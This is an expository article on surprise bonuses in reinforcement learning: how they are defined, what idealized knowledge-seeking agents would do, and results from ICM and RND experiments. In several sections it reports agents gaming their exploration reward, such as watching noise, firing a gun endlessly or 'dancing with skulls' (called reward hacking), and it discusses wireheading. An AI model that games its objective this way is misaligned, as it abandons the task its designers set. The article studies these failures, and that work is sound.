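# Surprise-based objectives in reinforcement learning and whether they can be kept subordinate to the task

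## What does it mean to reward an agent for surprise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, or reward. The reward normally reflects a task that a designer chose, such as winning points in a video game or making a simulated robot walk. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built agents that receive a reward for encountering something they failed to predict. The agent's own learning system generates this *surprise bonus*, and designers usually add it to the task reward so that the agent explores. The risk is that the agent may keep seeking surprises and leave the task undone. Whether designers can keep the bonus subordinate to the task depends partly on what they mean by "surprise" and "subordinate", and researchers use both words in several ways.

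### Reinforcement learning in one small maze

Take a maze of a dozen squares, with the exit four moves from the start. The square the agent stands on is the *state*. A move up, down, left or right is an *action*, and a *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The *reward* is a number that arrives after every move: here 1 for stepping onto the exit, which ends the episode, and 0 for anything else. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards to come, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes in the standard way:

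G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the direct route has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, because its only reward arrives on the fourth move. A ten-move route to the same exit has a return of about 0.39.

The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each square when the agent follows that policy. An *optimal policy* has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every square. In this maze it takes the shortest way out, and its values fall from 1 beside the exit to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 at the start. A maze with two equally short routes has more than one optimal policy, so theorists refer to the set of optimal policies.

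The agent has no map and must learn all this from experience. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each move, it shifts Q(s, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, ·), the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next square. Information about the exit thus spreads backwards through the table one square at a time.

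### Why designers add a bonus

The agent can learn this way only if it sometimes reaches the exit. Suppose the maze takes twenty moves to solve and every wrong move sends the agent back to the start. An agent that picks among four directions at random will get out on one attempt in 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Until it does, every reward is 0 and every entry in the table stays at 0, so the agent can't use the table to tell good moves from bad ones.

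Random exploration can fail even without trapdoors. Agents usually explore by occasionally taking a random move instead of the one that looks best. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) illustrates the problem on a plain grid, where the agent stays near its starting point because its random moves don't add up to progress in any direction. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard example of a hard exploration problem. The player must get through rooms full of traps to score very occasional points, and most published agents averaged close to zero, according to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016).

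A designer could write in some intermediate rewards by hand, say for getting nearer to the exit. But to pay for real progress through a maze one has to know the shortest path, as Aubret and colleagues point out, and at that point one has already solved the maze. A surprise bonus needs no such knowledge. The agent predicts badly in places it hasn't been, so paying for bad predictions pushes it outward. The agent then trains on the sum

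r = r_task + β × r_surprise

where β sets the weight of the bonus.

Rewarding surprise works, at least on tasks where rewards are rare. Bellemare and colleagues rewarded their agent for reaching rarely seen screens, and within 50 million frames it was getting through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried five simulated control tasks with very rare rewards. The median score without a bonus was zero on all five, while a surprise bonus gave good results on each. As a control, they also tried a bonus computed from a prediction model with random parameters that never learned. That was enough for the easiest task, in which a car must climb a hill, but it failed on most of the others. This suggests that the prediction model's learning matters and that the bonus does more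 than add randomness to the agent's behavior.

The learning algorithm receives the sum of the task reward and the surprise bonus as a single number. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) starts from the premise that where a reward signal originates makes no difference to the learning process. With β = 1, a unit of surprise counts as much as reaching the exit. The task reward is a fixed function of what happens in the maze, but the bonus also depends on what the agent has already seen, so the same square earns a smaller bonus on a later visit. β can also change during training. Achiam and Sastry rescaled theirs at every iteration to cap the average bonus, at 0.001 on four of the five tasks.

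### Five measures and three coins

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) catalogues 18 mathematical definitions of surprise, mostly for use in neuroscience. Reinforcement learning uses about five quantities, and an example with three coins is enough to distinguish them. The agent knows that the first coin is fair and that the second lands heads 90% of the time. The third coin lands either heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time, and the agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely.

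*Surprisal*, measured in bits, is −log₂ P(x), where P(x) is the probability the agent's model assigned to observation x beforehand. A fair coin yields 1 bit whichever way it lands. The coin of unknown bias also yields 1 bit on its first flip, since even odds between the two possibilities make heads and tails equally likely.

*Prediction error* is the distance between the forecast x̂ and the outcome x, usually squared as (x − x̂)². For a coin flip, x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and x̂ is the forecast probability of heads. Prediction error is a practical substitute for surprisal, and sometimes an exact one. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that if the model's forecasts are bell curves of a fixed width, squared error always rises and falls with surprisal.

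*Novelty* depends on how often the agent has been in a state or tried an action there, not on what it predicted. The common formula is 1/√N, where N is that count. Any coin scores 1 on its first flip and 0.1 on its hundredth. In a video game hardly any screen appears twice, so Bellemare and colleagues replaced N with a "pseudo-count", computed from how much a statistical model's probability for a screen image rises after the model is trained on that image once more.

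*Information gain* measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about how its world works. For each hypothesis h, take P_after(h) × log₂(P_after(h) / P_before(h)), and add up the results. The two known coins score zero, because no flip changes the agent's mind about them. When the third coin lands heads, the odds move from 50–50 to 90–10, and the gain is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53 bits. (Some researchers put the earlier belief first in this formula. Modirshanechi and colleagues do, under the name Bayesian surprise, and the same flip then scores 0.74.)

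*Learning progress* is the improvement in the agent's predictions after a model update, log₂ P_new(x) − log₂ P_old(x). After the third coin lands heads, the agent's probability for heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, a gain of 0.71 bits.

| Score for one first flip | Known fair coin | Known 90%-heads coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (bits) | 1 | 0.15 for heads, 3.32 for tails; 0.47 on average | 1 |
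| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.01 for heads, 0.81 for tails; 0.09 on average | 0.25 |
| Novelty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Surprisal and prediction error are the same for the fair coin and the unknown one, but the agent can learn something only from the unknown one. Of the unknown coin's 1 bit, about 0.53 bits is *reducible* (epistemic) uncertainty about which coin the agent has, which more flips will resolve. The other 0.47 bits is *irreducible* (aleatoric) uncertainty, the randomness that remains once the agent knows which coin it has. The fair coin's 1 bit is all irreducible.

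The gap between surprisal and knowledge grows with repetition. Over a thousand flips, the unknown coin yields about 470 bits of surprisal, of which at most 1 bit is knowledge about which of the two coins it is. The fair coin yields 1,000 bits, and the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that maximizes surprisal should therefore prefer the fair coin. Researchers call endless sources of surprisal like this "noisy TVs", after a screen full of static. *Mutual Information Surprise*, a 2025 paper, criticizes surprisal more generally for tracking statistical rarity rather than knowledge gained.

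Surprisal is used as a bonus mostly because the agent can't compute the better quantity. Achiam and Sastry started from the divergence between the environment's true probabilities and the model's, which is zero for a coin whose odds the agent has already learned. That divergence equals the average surprisal minus the entropy of the true probabilities, which is the irreducible part. The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so they dropped the entropy term, and without it the bonus also rewards pure noise. They acknowledged this and argued that it may not matter as long as the agent finds the task reward before its model gets so good that only noise still surprises it.

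Prediction error has the same defect. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, split the error into noise, bias and variance, and argue that a curious agent should seek the variance, which experience can reduce. But the agent observes only the total. For the unknown coin, that total is 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.16 would go away with more flips, but the agent cannot separate the two from a single flip.

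### Schmidhuber's two proposals

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model's predictions were wrong. As the model improved in one place, the reward there would shrink, and the controller would get "bored" and move on. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out that in a partly random environment, the controller settles on whatever is inherently unpredictable, where the errors never stop and the model never improves. Schmidhuber (2005) later wrote in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* that the first version had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a predictor with a high error would improve.

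Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward improvement in the world model's predictions rather than their error. A second module estimates how reliable those predictions are, and the agent's reward is the external reward, if there is any, plus the latest change in that estimate. Schmidhuber tested this in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The model's error on the fixed part fell up to ten times faster than it did under random search. The agent had no task besides improving the world model, so the experiment doesn't show whether curiosity would have interfered with one.

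### What "subordinate" can mean

People who say that a bonus won't harm the task can be promising quite different things.

People who say a surprise bonus is subordinate to the task may mean *policy invariance*, which means that adding the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies for the task unchanged. Simply summing the two rewards doesn't guarantee this. As *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) stresses, the policy that maximizes the sum may do worse on the task than the task's own optimal policy. Some bonuses are policy-invariant by construction, notably potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a function of the state to the reward. Policy invariance is a theorem about optimal policies, and it doesn't determine which policy an agent will end up with.

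They may mean a *performance floor*, a required level that the agent's task return must not fall below. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* sets the floor at the best achievable task return and looks for the policy with the largest combined return among those that reach it, but nobody knows the best achievable return in advance. A lower floor is easier to state and leaves slack. In the four-move maze, with γ = 0.9 and a floor of 0.5, the agent can spend three extra moves on surprises and still meet the floor.

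Or they may mean *trained performance*: an agent trained with the bonus does the task as well as one given the same training without it. Designers ultimately care about this, and generally only an experiment can settle it. The comparison can be too easy to pass. On the five control tasks of Achiam and Sastry, the median agent without a bonus scored zero, so any bonus would have passed. The test is informative only where an agent can learn the task without a bonus.

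A bonus that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a property called policy invariance, can still make a trained agent perform worse. Suppose a maze has two doors. The right door leads out and gives a reward of 1. The left door leads to a closet and gives 0, and the only move available in the closet ends the episode. A bonus of +10 for entering the closet and −10 for that final move cancels out when γ = 1, so every policy has the same return as before and going right is still optimal. But a Q-learner that starts with a table of zeros, overwrites each entry completely when it updates, and stops after trying each door once will have a value of 10 for the left door and 1 for the right. It will therefore go left, whereas without the bonus it would have gone right.

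One more trip to the closet would correct the table, but such failures can outlast a realistic amount of training. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also received a reward for relieving artificial "needs", such as seeing new views, and a button reset all the needs at once. An episode that fails the task can earn at most 0.75 in total, however often the agent presses the button. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than that, so every optimal policy solves the task if the agent sees the whole layout.

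After two million steps, agents with the button had learned the task in 1 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents trained on the task reward alone. Across four settings in which Metoyer let agents press the button without penalty, agents with the button learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, and agents with the needs but no button learned it in 71 of 80. This isn't a pure case of policy invariance, because the best policy also presses the button once or twice on its way to the goal, and the bonus rewards satisfied needs rather than surprise. But that policy still completes the task, which most agents trained with the button did not learn to do.

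A bonus can also help agents learn without a guarantee about optimal policies. Achiam and Sastry's surprisal bonus has no such guarantee, and in the long run it rewards noise, yet agents trained with it learned tasks on which agents without it scored zero.

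## What would an ideal agent do if surprise were all it wanted?

A trained agent's behavior depends on its learning algorithm and computing budget as well as its objective. To isolate the effect of the objective, theorists study an idealized agent that has unlimited computing power, learns by the exact rules of probability and receives no task reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes such an agent, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Orseau contrasted it with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent, which needs a "teacher" to define its rewards.

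### Predicting with a list of possible worlds

The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment. Each hypothesis ν assigns a probability to whatever the agent might observe next, given everything it has done and seen so far. Each also has a weight w, which is the agent's degree of belief in it. To predict an observation e, the agent takes the weighted average of all the hypotheses:

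ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e)

This average is the *Bayesian mixture*. After observing e, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it gave e a higher probability than the average did, and its weight drops to zero if it gave e zero probability. The coin of unknown bias is a small example, with two hypotheses weighted at ½ each.

For AIXI and its relatives, the list contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, and the weights favor simple ones. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. No algorithm can compute K in general, so nobody can build these agents exactly. According to Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, the only strong assumption is that the true environment is on the list.

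To choose an action, the agent considers every plan up to some horizon, every sequence of observations that might follow, and how each would change its beliefs. It then picks the plan with the highest expected total utility. AIXI's utility is the task reward. A knowledge-seeking agent uses one of these instead:

- Square: −ξ(e)
- Shannon: −log₂ ξ(e)
- Kullback–Leibler (KL): the entropy of the weights before observing e, minus their entropy afterwards

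The Square and Shannon agents are the purest cases of an objective that rewards improbable observations. They rank observations identically but score rare ones differently. The Square agent gives nearly the same score to a one-in-a-thousand event (−0.001) and a one-in-a-million event (−0.000001), while the Shannon agent scores the rarer event twice as high, at about 20 bits against 10. The Shannon agent's scores, called surprisals, add up over time, so it maximizes the expected surprisal of its whole history.

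The KL agent gets utility for becoming more certain about which world it is in. One observation can have negative utility if it undermines a firm belief, but the average over possible observations equals the expected information gain. Real learners can only approximate this quantity, but an ideal agent can calculate it. Its expected surprisal splits into a reducible and an irreducible part, as with the coin of unknown bias:

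expected surprisal = expected information gain + expected noise

The Shannon agent maximizes the whole left-hand side, and the KL agent maximizes only the information gain.

### A hundred steps with a coin and a card

As an example, the agent spends 100 steps in a room. On each step it can either toss a coin it knows is fair or look at the back of a card, which is printed with either 0 or 1. The digit never changes, and before looking, the agent considers 0 and 1 equally likely. The room may also contain a fair four-sided die.

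| How the agent spends 100 steps | Shannon total (bits) | Square total | KL total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses the coin every time | 100 | −50 | 0 |
| Looks at the card every time | 1 | −99.5 | 1 |
| Looks at the card once, then tosses the coin | 100 | −50 | 1 |
| Rolls the die every time | 200 | −25 | 0 |
| Looks at the card once, then rolls the die | 199 | −25.25 | 1 |

(These are expected totals, without discounting.)

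If each agent has to commit to either the coin or the card, the Shannon and Square agents choose the coin and the KL agent chooses the card. If they can switch freely, the Shannon and Square agents don't care whether they look at the card once, because the first look yields the same surprisal as a coin toss. When the die is also available, the Shannon and Square agents roll it 100 times and never find out what is on the card, because a roll yields 2 bits of surprisal and a look at the card yields 1. The KL agent looks at the card once and then has no preference about the other 99 steps, because there is nothing else in the room for it to learn.

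### Learning with and without noise

Agents that seek surprisal learn in a deterministic world. If every hypothesis gives each observation a probability of 0 or 1, the noise term is zero, and an observation can be improbable only because the agent doesn't yet know which hypothesis is true. The Shannon and KL objectives are then the same, as Jan Leike noted in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

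Both agents are also *strongly asymptotically optimal* in the class of all deterministic computable environments, as Leike and Hutter recount in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy, measured in the agent's own utility, converges to the best value any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. However, if the list includes hypotheses whose probabilities add up to less than 1, as happens with programs that may stop producing output, the Shannon agent can fail to seek knowledge even without noise.

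Random environments are a bigger problem. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Orseau why some ideal agents would "wirehead", or take control of their own inputs to feed themselves reward. Orseau answered that an agent can fake reward but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would plant in its environment. Orseau then conceded that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds. In a noisy one, it may "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which Orseau thought one could fairly call self-delusion. So the argument against faking applies to information gain but not to surprisal, which an agent can get from any fair coin.

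*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) makes information gain the agent's objective. It proves that the resulting KL agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, whereas AIXI is only guaranteed to learn how good its own policy is. The KL agent also doesn't treat noise as information, and it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

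Orseau told Muehlhauser that a knowledge-seeking agent sees no value in jumping into a trap where every observation is the same from then on. The agent gets utility for learning, and in the trap there is nothing left to learn. An agent rewarded for accurate prediction would have a reason to jump, because it could then predict every observation perfectly.

### Hooked on noise

Aslanides's thesis comes with software, AIXIjs, that runs small versions of these agents in a web browser. The small versions keep the utility functions above but use simplified models of a maze, and in most experiments they plan only six moves ahead.

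In a demonstration called "hooked on noise", Aslanides placed a noise source next to the agent's starting square. The source produced uniformly random observations from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to see elsewhere. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the KL agent ignored it and explored the maze normally.

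Aslanides also measured exploration in a 10 × 10 maze without that noise source. The only source of randomness was a dispenser, which gave a reward 75% of the time when the agent stood on it. The score is the percentage of reachable squares the agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs. In one version the agent had to learn the contents of each square separately, while in the other it knew the maze's layout and that there was exactly one dispenser, but not where it was.

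| Squares visited (mean ± one standard deviation) | Learns each square separately | Knows the layout, looks for one dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 98.8% ± 0.93 | 77.2% ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9% ± 7.8 | 66.2% ± 27.4 |
| Shannon | 72.7% ± 10.0 | 65.9% ± 29.6 |

The KL agent explored most in both versions, though its margin in the second was small compared with the spread between runs. In that version, an agent that has found the dispenser has nothing left to learn. The KL agent then wandered at random and came across some new squares. The Square and Shannon agents stayed on the dispenser, the only thing in the maze they still couldn't predict.

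The Shannon agent's low score in the first version may be partly due to the software. The planner needs an upper limit on utility, but surprisal has none, so Aslanides had to pick an arbitrary one and suspected that it distorted the agent's plans. The Square agent's utility has natural limits, so comparing its 87% with the KL agent's 99% is a fairer way to measure how much seeking improbable observations lowers the score.

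The Square and Shannon agents also collected more task reward than the agent built to maximize it. Aslanides had no good explanation for why the reward-maximizing agent did so badly, so I wouldn't conclude much from the comparison.

The surprise-seekers succeeded because the dispenser was the maze's only lasting source of randomness as well as its only source of reward. When the randomness came from somewhere else, as in the noise demonstration, the same agents stayed with the noise.

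### Trying everything

An agent that maximizes reward also has to explore, since a better source of reward may be somewhere it hasn't looked. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) worked out what happens to an agent that explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal for task reward in every computable environment. Despite the paper's title, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, their agents get no utility from surprise.

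Their theorem states that, with probability 1, any event E either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following some fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent must eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of that ability "incapacitation", because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose it without losing many other abilities.

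The theorem depends on a *No Heaven* assumption. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and value is a weighted average of future rewards, so a value of 1 means maximal reward forever. The assumption is that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. Maximal rewards can still occur infinitely often, as long as they don't carry nearly all of the weight in the average. Without the assumption, an agent that recognized it was in heaven could safely stop exploring.

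The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, but it tries some plan five times in a recurring situation and then never again. Imagine a second computable world that matches the real one exactly, except that a sixth try brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves identically. In the imagined world, a sixth try would have a value of 1, but by No Heaven the agent's actual value stays below that and the gap never closes. The agent therefore isn't asymptotically optimal in the imagined world, which contradicts the assumption.

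The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring, including any plan that might destroy it. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and approaches zero as the attempts continue. Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker version of this result for agents whose performance gap vanishes only on average over time.

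One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying unlikely.

### Ways out

One option is to give up asymptotic optimality. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may eventually stop exploring because the expected benefit no longer justifies the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of ½ and an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5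 for never trying it. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent should stop, even though it may be giving up a better reward forever.

Another option is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that hands control to a mentor with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

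Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every step after the agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee could still cause a disaster while pursuing reward on its own. It also requires a mentor who can be trusted to avoid the relevant dangers.

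Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to make sure a child can recover from its mistakes. They suggest that artificial agents may also need a theory of parenting.

### From reward-seeking agents to surprise bonuses

The theorem doesn't imply that an agent rewarded for surprise will destroy itself. The agents it covers try everything because any untried plan might lead to more reward, and the proof doesn't use novelty or surprisal. A Shannon agent beside a rich enough noise source has no reason to try anything else. The KL agent should avoid destruction, because a destroyed agent learns nothing more.

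The theorem does apply to some agents that use information gain as a means to reward. BayesExp, one of the three that Mentee outperformed, normally maximizes expected task reward, but it switches to the KL agent's objective for a while whenever the information it expects to gain from exploring exceeds a threshold. The threshold shrinks over time, but the agent starts with only finite uncertainty to remove, so it explores less and less often. In the long run, its average task performance approaches the best available from wherever it is.

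In that sense BayesExp keeps its curiosity subordinate to the task, but "wherever it happens to be" can include a trap. No policy does better from inside a trap, so a trapped agent counts as optimal. The KL objective steers an agent away from traps it can foresee, but in AIXIjs, as Aslanides explains, the only way to tell a trap from an empty square is to step on it. An exploration bonus can therefore fade on schedule and still make the agent fail the whole task, if it leads to a single irreversible mistake.

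## What have trained agents done when rewarded for surprise?

Engineers estimate surprise with neural networks, which learn from the agent's experience while the agent is still learning. The agent's behavior depends partly on what those networks predict poorly. Most of the evidence comes from video games and simulated mazes, and the best-known experiments date from 2018.

### Two standard bonuses

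A model that predicts every pixel of the next screen can make most of its errors on details that don't matter. The *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (ICM), which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts a compressed description of the screen instead. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni explain how it works in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Suppose action a has just taken the agent from state s to state s′.

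1. An embedding network φ turns each state into a list of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′), called its *features*.
2. An inverse model takes both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes are used to adjust φ, so the features keep whatever helps to identify the action and lose the rest.
3. A forward model f takes φ(s) and a, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The bonus is the squared distance between that prediction and the truth, ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖².

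The forward model also trains on what just happened, so a predictable move earns less each time the agent repeats it.

The second step filters out some noise. Clouds drifting across the background don't help determine whether the agent turned left or right, so φ can drop them. But the filter doesn't remove noise that the agent causes. If pressing a button brings up a random picture, a new picture is strong evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training favors keeping it in φ. The forward model can't predict which picture will come next, so the bonus never runs out. ICM therefore responds to both reducible and irreducible uncertainty about things the agent can affect.

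In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) proposed Random Network Distillation (RND), a bonus that uses two networks. The *target* network has fixed random settings and turns each observation x into an arbitrary list of numbers, f(x). The *predictor* network trains to produce the same list, f̂(x), for the observations the agent has met. The bonus is the predictor's error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², which doesn't involve predicting the future. The predictor matches the target well only on observations similar to ones it has trained on, so a large error indicates something new.

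Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of it.

A forward model and RND reward a fair coin flip differently. The forward model has to predict the result before the coin lands, so its squared error stays at 0.25 however many flips it has seen. RND's predictor receives a picture of the coin after it has landed, and there are only two pictures to learn, so the bonus soon falls to nearly zero. RND measures novelty because its bonus reflects reducible uncertainty about the target network's output. An endless supply of new pictures would still earn a bonus.

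Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a model too limited to represent the target, and training that fails to find the best model available. Only the first is a good reason to explore. RND avoids the problem of randomness because its target network, once its settings are fixed, always gives the same output for the same input. It avoids the problem of a limited model because the predictor is able to represent the target network. But training can still fail to find the best predictor.

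### Playing without a score

Designers normally add surprise bonuses to a task reward. For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the bonus alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robotics tasks and two 3D mazes. The bonus was a forward model's squared prediction error, measured in ICM-style features or in the features of a fixed random network.

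"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" hid the end of each episode from the agents. An end-of-episode signal can give away a lot about the task, because in games like Breakout an agent can score highly just by trying to stay alive.

Agents rewarded for surprise rather than points still outscored a randomly acting agent in most of the Atari games: 75% of them with ICM-style features and 70% with random features. In Super Mario Bros., the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant began to walk. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

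Breakout shows why this can happen. The player scores by knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball. Each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and the next bounce harder to predict, so a curious agent scores points as a by-product. When the agent runs out of lives, the wall returns to its original state, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well. The agent therefore has a reason to stay alive, even though it gets no reward for survival itself. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers often lead players through a game by showing them new things, so an agent that seeks novelty would also tend to score well.

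That explanation also suggests that curiosity should help less in games where the score has little to do with exploration. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play, which Burda and colleagues attributed either to this kind of mismatch or to an agent that explored badly. Beating random play is also a low bar. The study shows that curiosity can produce useful behavior in environments that people designed to be interesting, but it can't show that curiosity gives way to a task when the two conflict, because these agents had no task.

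A smaller part of the study did include a task reward. The agent had to cross a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. It learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. It never found the goal using the task reward alone, but with a curiosity bonus it typically learned to reach the goal every time. In preliminary tests on five Atari games with rare rewards, adding the bonus at a weight of 0.01 raised the score in four.

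### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues hadn't seen their agents get stuck on noise in the games, so they built an environment where this should happen. They put a television in the same maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the TV to a random channel.

The television drastically slowed learning, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when given enough time. Unlike the ideal Shannon agent, these agents also received a task reward, and once an agent has found the goal, the learning algorithm can weigh that reward against the surprise from the channels. The slowed agents that reached the goal still did better than PPO without a bonus, which had never reached it in the maze without a television.

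A similar problem appeared in an environment with no added television. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity Through Reachability*, trained ICM agents to find a goal in DMLab, a collection of first-person 3D environments, with a new maze layout each time. One of the nine actions was to fire a gun. Firing didn't help them find the goal, but it changed the picture on the screen, and the agents learned to fire persistently. Savinov and colleagues call this "couch-potato" behavior because the agent can get its bonus without going anywhere.

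ICM's filter doesn't exclude the gun or the remote control, because the agent's own actions produce the unpredictable pictures. Savinov and colleagues instead gave a bonus only for observations that would take more than a few steps to reach from anything in the agent's memory of the current episode. Where rewards were very rare, agents with this bonus reached the goal at least twice as often as ICM agents. Since this compares two bonuses, we can't tell from it whether the ICM agents would have done better with no bonus.

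### Dancing with skulls

In 2018, RND greatly improved on earlier results in Montezuma's Revenge. Its agents averaged 8,152 points, above the human average of 4,753, and the best version often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. In a section titled "dancing with skulls", Burda and colleagues report that these agents also behaved oddly, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off bridges that kept disappearing.

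The agent probably sought out danger because it was rare in its experience, though nobody rewarded danger itself. Touching the skull kills the agent, so close encounters with it make up only a small part of that experience, and the predictor has trained on few screens like them. The bonus therefore stays high near the skull for longer than it does in an empty corridor.

In the original account, the dancing frequently began after the agent had collected all the task rewards it knew how to obtain reliably, so the main loss was the chance to find more in the remaining time. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes the behavior more harshly, as coming at the expense of playing the game. It cites the dancing as a case of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

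To finish the first level, the player must get through two locked doors at the end. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the agent must leave two easier doors shut and forgo the immediate reward for opening them. The RND agent's bonus was strong enough to keep it playing with a skull, but the bonus for saving keys to reach new rooms later was too small to make up for the lost reward. The agent only rarely stumbled on the right strategy.

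A tendency to seek near misses would matter in a robot even after it had finished its task, because a robot that misjudges a jump may not be able to start again as a game agent can.

### Agents that could have managed without a bonus

Many of these experiments used tasks that an agent couldn't learn without help, which makes it hard to see any harm a bonus does. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues chose tasks that PPO can often learn from the task reward alone. They used MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of squares. An agent that succeeds receives more reward the sooner it finishes.

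They compared an agent without a bonus to agents with one of three:

- a count bonus, using the 1/√N formula for novelty
- a maximum-entropy bonus, which pays the agent for keeping its own choice of actions random
- ICM

The maximum-entropy bonus depends on the agent's policy, not on what the agent observes, so it isn't a surprise bonus. Each type of agent also had a version with *generalized reward matching*, a correction that later subtracts the bonus so that, in theory, the task's best policies stay the same. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trained ten agents of each type on each of five maps and tuned the weight of the bonus by hand.

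On three of the maps, at least one bonus helped agents learn. One was a small map where the agent must fetch a key to unlock a door, and two out of ten agents failed there without a bonus. Two out of ten also failed without a bonus on a map where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, but all ten learned that map with the count bonus or ICM. On a larger version of the key map, no agent learned the task without a bonus, while four out of ten learned it with the count bonus and six out of ten with the corrected count bonus.

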